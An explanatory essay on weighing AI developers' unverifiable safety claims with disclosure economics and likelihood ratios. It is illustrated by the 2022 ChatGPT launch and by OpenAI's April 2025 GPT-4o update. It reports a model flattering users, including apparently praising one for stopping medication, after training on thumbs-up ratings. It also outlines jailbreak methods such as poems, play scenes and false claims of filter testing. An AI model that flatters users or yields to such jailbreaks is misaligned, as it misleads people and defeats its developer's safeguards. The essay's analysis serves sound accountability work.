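# How to judge an AI company's transparency commitments when its safety claims cannot be checked from outside

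## What outsiders can check, and how to weigh what they cannot

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly make public safety claims, which are statements that a model, a precaution or a decision keeps risk below some level. They say, for example, that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, or that the safeguards around it are strong enough for release. They also make transparency commitments, which are voluntary promises to publish something about their safety work or its results. If a law or contract requires a company to publish, with a penalty for breach, that duty is a disclosure obligation.

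Users, journalists, investors, legislators and most researchers can seldom test a safety claim themselves, so they judge a company by what it publishes, what it leaves out and how it behaves. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly in the context of sellers, job applicants and company managers, and much of what they found applies to AI.

### What developers publish and what they keep

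A system card is published with a model and describes the model's behaviour, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards. A model card is the older and usually shorter version. A safety framework is a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk report is an argument, with evidence, about how much risk the company's models pose, including models that only its own staff use. Companies also publish accounts of incidents.

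*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) reviews the main documents as they stood in June 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.3, May 2026), which the company calls voluntary, includes risk reports and external review. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) also covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

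None of these documents verifies anything by itself. A reader of a system card learns that the company ran a test and what it concluded. The company keeps private the raw test records, the unreleased models, the staff arguments before the release and the security details. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds outside those conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Samadi grades the quality of a document separately from confidence in the evidence behind it, because a clear and well-organised report can rest on records that nobody outside the company has seen.

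One of Samadi's worked examples is OpenAI's commitment to publish, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying. Samadi gives the commitment three points out of four for scope, because OpenAI partly decides which deployments count as major, and two out of four for evidence, because the passage contains no detail on test methods. OpenAI also reserves the right to redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety.

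Some of this secrecy is clearly justified. A full record of how testers coaxed a model into explaining a pathogen could teach others to do the same. Details of how a company guards its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be useful to thieves. Once test questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores lose much of their meaning. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny but accept that many relevant details should stay confidential.

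A company with something to hide can give the same reasons. Readers can't tell whether a passage was cut because it would help a terrorist or because it would embarrass management or help a plaintiff's lawyer. A company can excuse more cuts by citing intellectual property than by citing security, since almost anything about how it trains and tests a model has some commercial value.

An outside reviewer, a person or body that the developer does not employ and that examines its evidence, can get past part of this. But Brundage and colleagues point out that reviewers usually work under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the review. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They place the best of current practice at the lowest level, and an auditor could rule out serious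 deception by the company only at the highest, which is not yet feasible. (Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that already test models for developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would stand to gain from more auditing. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for audits a little, though hardly their description of how weak the present ones are.)

### Three questions that people run together

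People arguing about whether to trust an AI company tend to mix up three questions: whether the safety claim is true, whether the company kept its promise to disclose, and whether it is competent at the work the claim depends on.

A company can publish a promised report on time and still be wrong about its model because its tests missed something. A company can also skip a promised report on a model that turns out to be harmless. Good engineers can work for managers who mislead the public, and honest people can lack the skills their work requires.

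Whether a company kept its word is usually the easiest thing to check, since anyone can look for the document, although a phrase like "major deployments" leaves room for argument. Publishing the document does not make its contents true, but failing to publish it is some evidence that the results were not reassuring, because a company with reassuring results had a reason to share them. Competence is harder to judge, partly because competence in one area may not carry over to another. A firm can keep a website running for hundreds of millions of people and still have little idea how to tell whether a model is concealing what it can do.

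### Putting numbers on a sign

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a form that suits this work:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. This follows from the more familiar version of the rule, in which the probability of a claim given some evidence is its prior probability, times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. When that expression is divided by the same expression for the claim being false, the overall probability of the evidence cancels.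 *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) builds a theory of favourable and unfavourable news on the likelihood ratio. In Milgrom's terms, news is neutral when it is equally probable whatever the truth is.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A reader thinks a firm is equally likely to be careful or careless, so the prior odds that it is careful are 1 to 1. Suppose that 60% of careful firms would allow an outside review of their evidence, and 20% of careless firms would. The firm allows one. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds that the firm is careful rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the firm had refused, the ratio would have been 40/80, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 2, or about 33%. A more suspicious reader, who started at 1 to 4, ends at 3 to 4 after the firm agrees and still thinks the firm is more likely to be careless than careful.

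The 20% matters as much as the 60%. People often ask only whether a careful company would do such a thing, and stop when the answer is yes. If 60% of careless firms would also allow the review, the ratio is 1 and the reader has learned nothing from the firm's consent. (The dispute over ChatGPT's feedback button is largely about this second percentage.)

Even a careful firm can be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of careful firms' safety claims are true, and 50% of careless firms' claims are. A reader who thinks the firm is equally likely to be careful or careless should give its claim a 70% chance of being true. If the firm's agreement to the review raises the odds that it is careful to three to one, that chance rises to 80%. The reviewer's findings are separate evidence, with their own likelihood ratio.

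Combining several signs takes more caution than weighing one, because they may share a cause. Three independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27. But if a firm publishes a report, invites a reviewer and opens a reporting channel all because one executive wanted the firm to look responsible, the three are close to being one sign, and the combined ratio is nearer 3.

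### Cheap talk and costly signals

Nobody has a sample of a hundred careful and a hundred careless AI companies to calculate the percentages from, so the best guide is how much each kind of firm would stand to lose by an act.

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker faces the same effort and penalties whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect reports only a broad category that contains the truth. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two sides' interests are.

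A small version of the model, with made-up figures, shows why. A model's safety lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and only its developer knows the value. The public wants to trust the model exactly as much as its safety deserves. The developer wants 0.1 more trust than that, but no more, since too much trust in a bad model ends in an accident. If the public believed exact figures, the developer would always add 0.1, so the public can't rely on them. Two rough categories do work, with the line between them at 0.3. When the developer reports "low", the public assumes the average of the lower range, 0.15, and when it reports "high", the public assumes 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Developers below the line prefer to report "low" and those above it prefer "high", so their reports are truthful. If the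 gap in interests grows from 0.1 to 0.25, even this two-category report stops being credible. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* covers the extreme cases, in which talk can reveal everything if interests are identical and conveys nothing if they are directly opposed.

An AI developer's interests overlap with the public's, since a disaster would hurt the company too. They differ over release dates, market share and how much risk to take for either. So a company's unsupported claim is some evidence, but it doesn't justify the precision with which companies like to state such claims.

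A costly signal is an act that would cost an unsafe or careless company more than a careful one. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which Spence asked how education could reveal ability to an employer even if it taught nothing useful. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, and y units of education cost the first group y but the second only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker who gets 1.5 units nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. A less able worker would net only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't get the education. Employers are therefore right to believe that workers who meet the requirement are the able ones, and the same would be true of any requirement between 1 and 2.

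If education instead cost everyone y/2, the less able worker would also net 1.25 and enrol. The diploma would still take time and money, but it would no longer distinguish able workers from less able ones. It was informative because it cost the less able worker more, and talk about a company's sacrifices often overlooks this kind of difference. The size of a safety budget alone is little evidence of care if a careless firm could pay for one as easily and gain as much good publicity. Opening the test records to a hostile expert is better evidence, because a firm with bad records loses more by doing so.

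Spence adds in a footnote that the costs of a signal can correlate with one kind of ability and not another. A signal that distinguishes good software engineers from bad ones may not help distinguish firms that can control a dangerous model from firms that can't.

Spence's model also assumes that people enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers are few and release models repeatedly, so a false statement can make people less likely to believe them later. This makes their statements somewhat more credible, provided that somebody eventually discovers the false ones.

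Outsiders can check some statements more easily than others. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, contrasts a diamond seller who states a stone's weight, which any third party can check, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check, mainly because the claim is too vague. An AI company's claim that "our safeguards are sufficient" is vague in the same way. The company could instead name a test, a score and a date. If it has to keep a text secret for now, it could publish a hash commitment, a short code that later proves the text already existed and has not changed. Where quality is too hard to describe or check, Grossman's answer is a warranty. The seller promises to pay if the product breaks down, and the buyer can see whether it has. Such a promise is worth less for the worst harms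 that AI companies discuss, because the damage could exceed the value of everything the company owns.

### When silence counts as bad news

In cheap-talk models, the speaker can lie without penalty. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a seller can keep quiet but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum. AI developers fall somewhere in the middle, since a leak or a lawsuit may or may not expose a false statement in a system card.

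Grossman gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. So even a monopolist who will never meet these buyers again does best to give the true number.

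Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show the same thing happening in steps with a classroom example. Students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that at first only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 looks better by revealing their grades, and does so. The remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the very worst students have a reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. By the end, the buyer assumes that any withheld fact is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom describes as "extreme skepticism".

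Applying this argument directly to AI would go too far, because it would mean treating every unpublished test as a disaster. By Milgrom's own account, the argument relies on a buyer who can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know" and who knows how many facts the seller holds. Milgrom left the case where that number is unknown to others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information that would not harm the business. In the model that Smith teaches from this paper, the manager may not have the information and cannot prove that. If one student in four in the classroom example has never received a grade, and nobody can tell which, Smith's equation implies that everyone with a grade below about 2.67 now stays silent. Half of the silent students have nothing to report and half are hiding a poor grade.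 The group's average is also 2.67, well above the grades most of those hiding received. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a case closer to safety testing, in which a seller's product test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results, keeps quiet about bad ones and lets buyers suppose that the test was inconclusive.

Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI developer ran, so this model often fits. But a student without a grade has done nothing wrong, while a developer that never tested for a serious and well-known danger has been careless. Silence about such a danger therefore reflects badly on the developer, whether it skipped the test or withheld the result. Outsiders can infer very little from silence about an obscure test that few firms would think to run.

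Unravelling also stops when disclosure carries a penalty, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. In the class where everyone has a grade, suppose revealing it carries a penalty equivalent to 0.3 grade points. A student then reveals a grade only if it is more than 0.3 above the average of the silent students. If grades are spread evenly, students below 2.6 stay silent, and their average is 2.3. A larger penalty raises the cutoff, and once the penalty reaches a full grade point, nobody reveals a grade. For a company, the penalty may be the work of verifying a result or the help that disclosure gives competitors. For an AI developer, it may be the help that disclosure gives attackers.

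Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the paper, that the threshold for disclosure drops when a secret loses its commercial value over time. This could help to explain why companies publish some figures late. It also gives outsiders a fair test of a security excuse. A company that withholds the details of a vulnerability until engineers have fixed it should be able to publish them afterwards. No such deadline applies to instructions for making a pathogen, because they remain dangerous.

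To choose between the models, Smith advises asking whether the company clearly has the information. If it does, the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for its silence. If it is unclear whether the company has the information, Dye's account may fit better. Samadi's scoring similarly gives little or no credit for an item that a company does not report, but it can give some for a redaction (a passage removed before the public sees the document) if the company explains what it removed and why. A marked redaction at least shows readers that the information exists. A safety framework that lists the tests in advance shows readers which results to expect, so they can notice if one is missing.

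A long report can also mislead through selective disclosure, which means publishing the favourable part of what one knows and withholding the rest. Milgrom analysed a case in which a seller has many facts about a product but the buyer can take in only a few, so the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. Readers can sensibly treat a report of five good results from twenty tests the same way, but only if they know that there were twenty tests.

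Legal risk can change what a company's silence implies. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that companies volunteer less good news when they risk a lawsuit for failing to disclose bad news. Because hiding a fault is dangerous under that threat, a company with none to report can stay silent without seeming to hide one.

These models are all simplifications. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a later survey of the field, Verrecchia (2001) found no unifying theory, only many highly stylised models that each cover a small part of the subject. Smith adds that managers volunteer bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid being sued. The models are better at showing which facts would make silence strong evidence of bad news than at giving the probability to use in Bayes' rule.

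That percentage also depends on the reference standard, meaning the careless firm one compares the company with. An act that puts a developer well ahead of an ordinary software firm may be no evidence that it could make a very powerful AI safe. Brundage and colleagues find that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

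## The launch of ChatGPT in 2022: is a feedback button a sign of competence?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It ran on a language model from the company's GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI had trained it partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those ranked highly. This training led ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests. Within a day, users had found several jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some people asked for a poem or a scene from a play that contained the forbidden instructions. Others told ChatGPT that they were improving its filters and needed an example of a bad answer.

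Outsiders could see all of this, but not whether OpenAI had expected it. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued about whether it had. They agreed on most of the visible facts but drew opposite conclusions.

### Did the jailbreaks surprise OpenAI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, guessed that OpenAI's staff believed they were trying hard at precautions, but that nobody on the team was really creative about breaking things, let alone as creative as the whole internet.

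A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had badly misjudged what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI (2022) had written in its announcement that ChatGPT "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and the attacks were so easy to find that the staff had very probably found some. The commenter thought it reasonable to release the model anyway, since anyone could already find the same information with a search engine, and coaxing it out of ChatGPT in verse would save little time. But the commenter also suspected that people at OpenAI told each other that creative attacks were a useful source of lessons, and overstated this to justify shipping faster.

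Someone else brought up a recent Anthropic study in which 324 crowd workers tried to break a similar chatbot. They got much less out of it than the internet got out of ChatGPT. But Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that the model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character. The study supports both sides. If one leading developer knew about role-play attacks before ChatGPT came out, another probably did too. But the study also suggests that a few hundred paid testers can miss a lot of what the public will find, which is close to Yudkowsky's point.

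Yudkowsky later withdrew part of his argument. ChatGPT's replies often denied abilities that it plainly had, and he had taken this as a sign that OpenAI believed it had trained those abilities away. Others explained that the model was probably generalising from a few human-written refusals, and he accepted that OpenAI had not trained it to give each individual reply.

### The missing evaluation

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI published a plan for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagreed with the plan but praised the company for having one and publishing it. Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* passed on their request that Anthropic and DeepMind do the same, and an invitation to readers to criticise OpenAI's plan.

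One reader took up the invitation on 18 January 2023 with a post called *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*. The title refers to a management checklist for goals, which should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The author judged that the plan fell short on every item, and also complained about transparency. The plan called for OpenAI to be open about how well its alignment techniques worked in practice, but seven weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, which seemed not to have gone as the company expected, OpenAI had not published an evaluation.

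A commenter asked why anyone thought the launch had gone differently from what OpenAI expected, and the author quoted Yudkowsky's guess. The commenter called this very weak evidence, because the jailbreaks had done no known damage and had given OpenAI data for preventing them, and suggested that this might have been the strategy all along. The author conceded that the evidence was weak, but thought the evidence for a deliberate strategy was weaker. The author added that outsiders still had to speculate about such questions even though OpenAI had committed itself to transparency about them.

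The commenter then gave three reasons for thinking that OpenAI had planned to collect training data. OpenAI had quickly used what it learned to make jailbreaks much rarer, ChatGPT sometimes coloured a question red to mark it as illegitimate but answered it anyway, and users had a feedback button for reporting mistakes. To the commenter, the design seemed to put gathering data ahead of preventing every bad answer.

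The author then suggested that the two of them were applying different standards. OpenAI did well on all three counts compared with an ordinary company, but a feedback button was "absolutely expected" of a company able to solve the alignment problem, and even Yudkowsky's proposal to publish hashes of known attacks should have been obvious to such a company.

### What the button is evidence of

Likelihood ratios help to show where the two were talking past each other. All the percentages in this table are invented.

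| Claim about the firm | Chance of a button if the claim is true | Chance of a button if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It has a working support process | 99% | 10% | 9.9 |
| It is a strong software firm, not an ordinary one | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |
| It could make very powerful AI safe | 99% | 97% | 1.02 |
| It expected users to jailbreak its model within a day | 95% | 95% | 1 |

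Someone who starts at even odds that a firm has a working support process should be about 91% confident after seeing a feedback button. This assumes a 10% chance that a firm without such a process would still put up a button and never read what comes in. The button should raise a 50% estimate that the firm is strong rather than ordinary to only about 52%. A 1% estimate that the firm could make very powerful AI safe should stay at roughly 1%.

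A missing button would have been much more informative. With the same numbers, only 1% of strong firms lack one, against 10% of ordinary firms, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and would lower the reader's probability that the firm is strong from 50% to about 9%. Calling a feature "absolutely expected" means that a firm gets almost no credit for having it but loses a lot for lacking it.

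The last row matters most for the dispute, because the commenter offered the button as evidence about what OpenAI had planned. A firm that expected its safeguards to hold would still want a way for users to report wrong answers, and OpenAI knew that ChatGPT gave plenty of those. So the button is about as likely either way. (Collecting users' ratings is also no guarantee of good training data, as OpenAI found with a ChatGPT update in 2025.)

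The red labels are better evidence. Suppose that 60% of firms that cared mainly about collecting data would flag a question and answer it anyway, but only 30% of firms that cared mainly about avoiding bad answers would. The likelihood ratio is then 2. But when OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it expected its content filter to miss some harmful material and flag some harmless material. A firm that doesn't trust its filter has a good reason to warn users instead of blocking them, even if it doesn't care about collecting data. If that raises the 30% to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2.

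The quick repairs add little on this particular question, since a firm that the jailbreaks had caught off guard would have hurried too.

The announcement is the strongest evidence that OpenAI planned to learn from users. OpenAI asked for feedback through the interface, hoped to hear about issues it was "not already aware of", and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. But it said it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could come up in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning when nobody was trying to trick the model. It also asked for help with novel risks, which could include jailbreaks, but a company whose main purpose was to collect jailbreaks would probably have asked for them more directly. The commenter was right that OpenAI had planned to gather feedback, but had much weaker evidence for suggesting that being jailbroken was part of the plan.

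### A question of fact and a question of standards

The commenter was not satisfied by the talk of different standards, and objected that whether the release went as OpenAI expected is a question of fact, not of how good OpenAI ought to be. The commenter added that critics who get such facts wrong make it easy for people inside the company to dismiss them. The author agreed that the question was factual and said that OpenAI could easily answer it.

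The objection is correct. The author's reply raises the bar for OpenAI, but that does not show what its staff believed the day before the launch. They could have fully foreseen the jailbreaks and still been nowhere near able to solve alignment. The commenter was arguing for the first claim and the author for the second, so neither had refuted the other.

"OpenAI expected it" could mean that the staff knew jailbreaks were possible, that they knew ordinary users would find many of them on the first day, or that they released the model partly to collect them. OpenAI's warning about harmful instructions is good evidence that they knew jailbreaks were possible. It is much weaker evidence that they foresaw the first day, because "sometimes" could describe one harmful answer in ten attempts or one in a million.

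The standard matters once we know whether OpenAI foresaw the jailbreaks, because it affects what we should conclude. If OpenAI did foresee them, it was good at predicting how its model would fail, but it also released safeguards it knew would not hold. That may be acceptable for a chatbot whose worst answers can be found with a web search, but it would be alarming for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

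Critics should be careful not to count both surprise and foresight against a firm's competence, though. If surprise would make competence less likely, foresight has to make it more likely. A critic may say that surprise would have shown incompetence and foresight would have shown recklessness, but those are separate charges, and evidence for one doesn't count towards the other.

Which standard to use depends on what the reader is deciding. A business choosing a chatbot for its customer service can reasonably compare OpenAI with other software suppliers. *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* considered whether the company could prevent a catastrophe. It quoted the line "reality doesn't grade on a curve" to make the point that being no worse than other companies would not help OpenAI do that.

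In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023) struggled with the same choice when OpenAI promised to become more cautious as its systems grew more powerful. He compared the promise to ExxonMobil saying it would do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He found it more believable from OpenAI, since there are real arguments for an AI company to change its behaviour later. But he also took seriously the possibility that OpenAI was a normal corporation putting out nice statements to defuse criticism. OpenAI could have made much the same statement in either case, so it did little to settle the matter.

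Prior beliefs matter a great deal when the evidence is this thin. The January post also raised the suspicion that OpenAI's alignment work might be for show, like corporate greenwashing. Another commenter replied that a vague plan could equally come from a company that was sincerely trying and had shared what it had so far. The post's author agreed that the accusation was very speculative, and said that a substantial part of the evidence for it was a private judgement about OpenAI's chief executive. That is a legitimate reason for suspicion, but it gives readers who don't share the judgement no reason to accept the conclusion.

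### What the staff said afterwards

More evidence comes from *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), a set of interviews with four of the people behind ChatGPT that *MIT Technology Review* published in March 2023. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that "it's not like we didn't know that jailbreaking was possible before the release". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the team had not completely missed the jailbreaks and that they were not very surprising.

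In the interviews, Leike also said that everybody at OpenAI had tried to break the model before launch, that outside groups had done the same, and that trusted users had tried it early. Agarwal said the testers found unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 already produced, which felt acceptable for a research preview. John Schulman, one of the company's founders, said that "limited evaluations" had shown the model to be a bit more factual and safe than others. Heaven writes that the team thought the standard it had set for earlier models was good enough.

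If the staff's account is accurate, Yudkowsky was wrong about some of the psychology. He imagined people who thought they were trying hard to take precautions and failed, whereas the staff describe a moderate effort on a product they didn't consider a new risk.

They said this three months later, when they had every reason to avoid looking foolish. Suppose that 95% of teams that had foreseen the jailbreaks would say so, and that 60% of teams that had not would say the same, some to protect their reputations and some because they misremembered. Teams that had foreseen the jailbreaks would then be about 1.6 times as likely to claim it, which makes the claim weak evidence. The same people also admitted to other surprises, which makes them slightly more believable. Most of these surprises were flattering, since they concerned ChatGPT's popularity, but Schulman's was less so. He had underestimated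 how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and thought that the team could have made better decisions when collecting training data.

Their statements are also not equally convincing. Leike's remark shows that he knew jailbreaks were possible, which few people doubted by then. Agarwal said she wasn't very surprised because users had to try "convoluted methods". But asking for a poem is not very convoluted, and in the same interview she said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past the refusals. None of the four said they had expected, before the launch, that the public would find so many jailbreaks in a day.

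OpenAI's staff may not have foreseen how quickly users would find ChatGPT's flaws. Willison (2023) quotes a report from *The Atlantic* in which an employee describes a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president announced that it had reached a million users within five days. Staff who expected at most a tenth of that number presumably also expected far fewer people to look for flaws, so even those who knew exactly where the weak points were could have misjudged how soon others would find them.

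According to the same report, many employees who were not directly involved in the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. This doesn't contradict Leike, because they may have helped to test the model without knowing the launch date. But it makes it seem less likely that the release was a carefully prepared exercise in collecting jailbreaks for safety research, since the safety staff would then presumably have been waiting for them.

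None of this is the evaluation requested in the January post. It would be unfair to call the transparency commitment broken after seven weeks, because the plan set no deadline and didn't say what OpenAI would publish. That vagueness is a weakness in the commitment. By March, though, OpenAI clearly had relevant information, because it had tested the model before release, studied the worst examples afterwards and added jailbreaks to its training and testing data. Publishing a working jailbreak might have helped attackers, but publishing the shares of known jailbreaks that worked at launch and that still worked in March would have helped them very little.

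### Writing the forecast down

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone at OpenAI had written down a forecast of ChatGPT's vulnerabilities precise enough to be proved wrong. He expected that many of the staff had since convinced themselves that they had foreseen the problems. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It affects honest people too, so interviews can't settle whether the staff foresaw the vulnerabilities.

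As a remedy, he proposed that companies record their predictions internally, in advance, and in enough detail to meet two conditions. The actual outcome should make the prediction true, and a much milder outcome should have pleasantly surprised the company. OpenAI's public warning that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions fails the second condition, because it would still have been correct if users had found only a single obscure jailbreak after a month.

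A useful forecast might have read: "We think there is an 80% chance that within 24 hours users will publicly demonstrate at least three general methods for getting past the refusals." Suppose a team that misunderstood its model's weaknesses would have put the chance at 10%. If the three methods appeared, the likelihood ratio between the two teams would be 80/10, or 8, which is far stronger evidence than a feedback button or an interview provides. If the refusals had held for the whole day, the ratio would have been 20/90, and the forecast would have counted against the team that predicted a quick break.

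The betting pool, though a joke among colleagues, shows how well it works to record a prediction in advance. Nobody can now claim that the participants expected a million users in the first week, because there is a number to compare with the outcome. There seems to be no recorded prediction about jailbreaks that could be checked in the same way.

Outsiders would need some safeguards before relying on a company's internal forecasts. The company has to be able to prove that it wrote each forecast before the event, and it should reveal every forecast it made on the subject, not only those that came true. The forecasts should cover harm as well as the number of jailbreaks, because the case for releasing ChatGPT rested on the claim that bad answers would do little damage.

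The same discipline would improve promises about the future. A reader who responded to Bensinger wanted OpenAI to state the assumptions behind its alignment plan, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a way to change course if they failed. In its charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI, and it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Alexander wanted to know who would decide that the chance was better than even, or that the rival was safety-conscious. He similarly suggested that OpenAI set firmer triggers in advance, so that it could not change the standard later.

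Even a perfect forecast of the first day would not have resolved the author's larger doubt, because it would have shown only that OpenAI knew how to break its model. The commenter who defended the company against Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was limited by its lack of a working strategy for stopping attacks, and that finding them had never been the hard part.

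## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings, a fault and a fast reversal

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people so heavily that they posted its replies online as jokes. Users' ratings helped to cause the problem, although the commenter who defended ChatGPT's feedback button in 2022 had seen it as a way for OpenAI to learn from mistakes. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) mentions a more serious case, a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

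### From the first complaints to the reversal

People were complaining before the update came out. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* links complaints on Reddit to an earlier GPT-4o update on 27 March. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces an 18 April post calling ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two explanations, gives the dates of what followed. The company started releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. On Sunday its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring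 the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, came out that week, and the longer one followed on 2 May.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with other users'. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who try out each version by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included a rule against it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

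### How good ratings can produce bad behaviour

OpenAI was still training ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 users each describe a plan, and 30 of the plans are bad. A candid model praises the good plans and criticises the bad ones, while a flattering model praises them all. If 80% of users give praise a thumbs-up, whether their plan is good or bad, but only 40% of users with bad plans give criticism a thumbs-up, the candid model gets 68 thumbs-up and the flattering model gets 80. Training on these ratings pushes the model towards flattery. The approval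 rate rises by 12 percentage points, and the number of users told that their bad plan is good rises from zero to 30.

Other reward signals can prevent this if they carry enough weight. Suppose the main signal gives criticism of a bad plan 0.8 and praise 0.5, while the ratings give criticism 0.4 and praise 0.8. With 30% of the weight on ratings, criticism earns 0.68 and praise 0.59. Engineers then consider two changes, each of which would add ten percentage points to the weight on ratings. Either change alone leaves criticism ahead, 0.64 to 0.62, but both together put praise ahead, 0.65 to 0.60. OpenAI described something similar, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own but the combination may have tipped the balance.

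The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that OpenAI had used to train the model. In the example, it would have shown a 12-point improvement.

Users also rate an answer before they find out whether the advice was any good. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps only if the company measures satisfaction accurately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version that OpenAI released. Users may return every day because they are satisfied or because they are growing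 dependent on the flattery.

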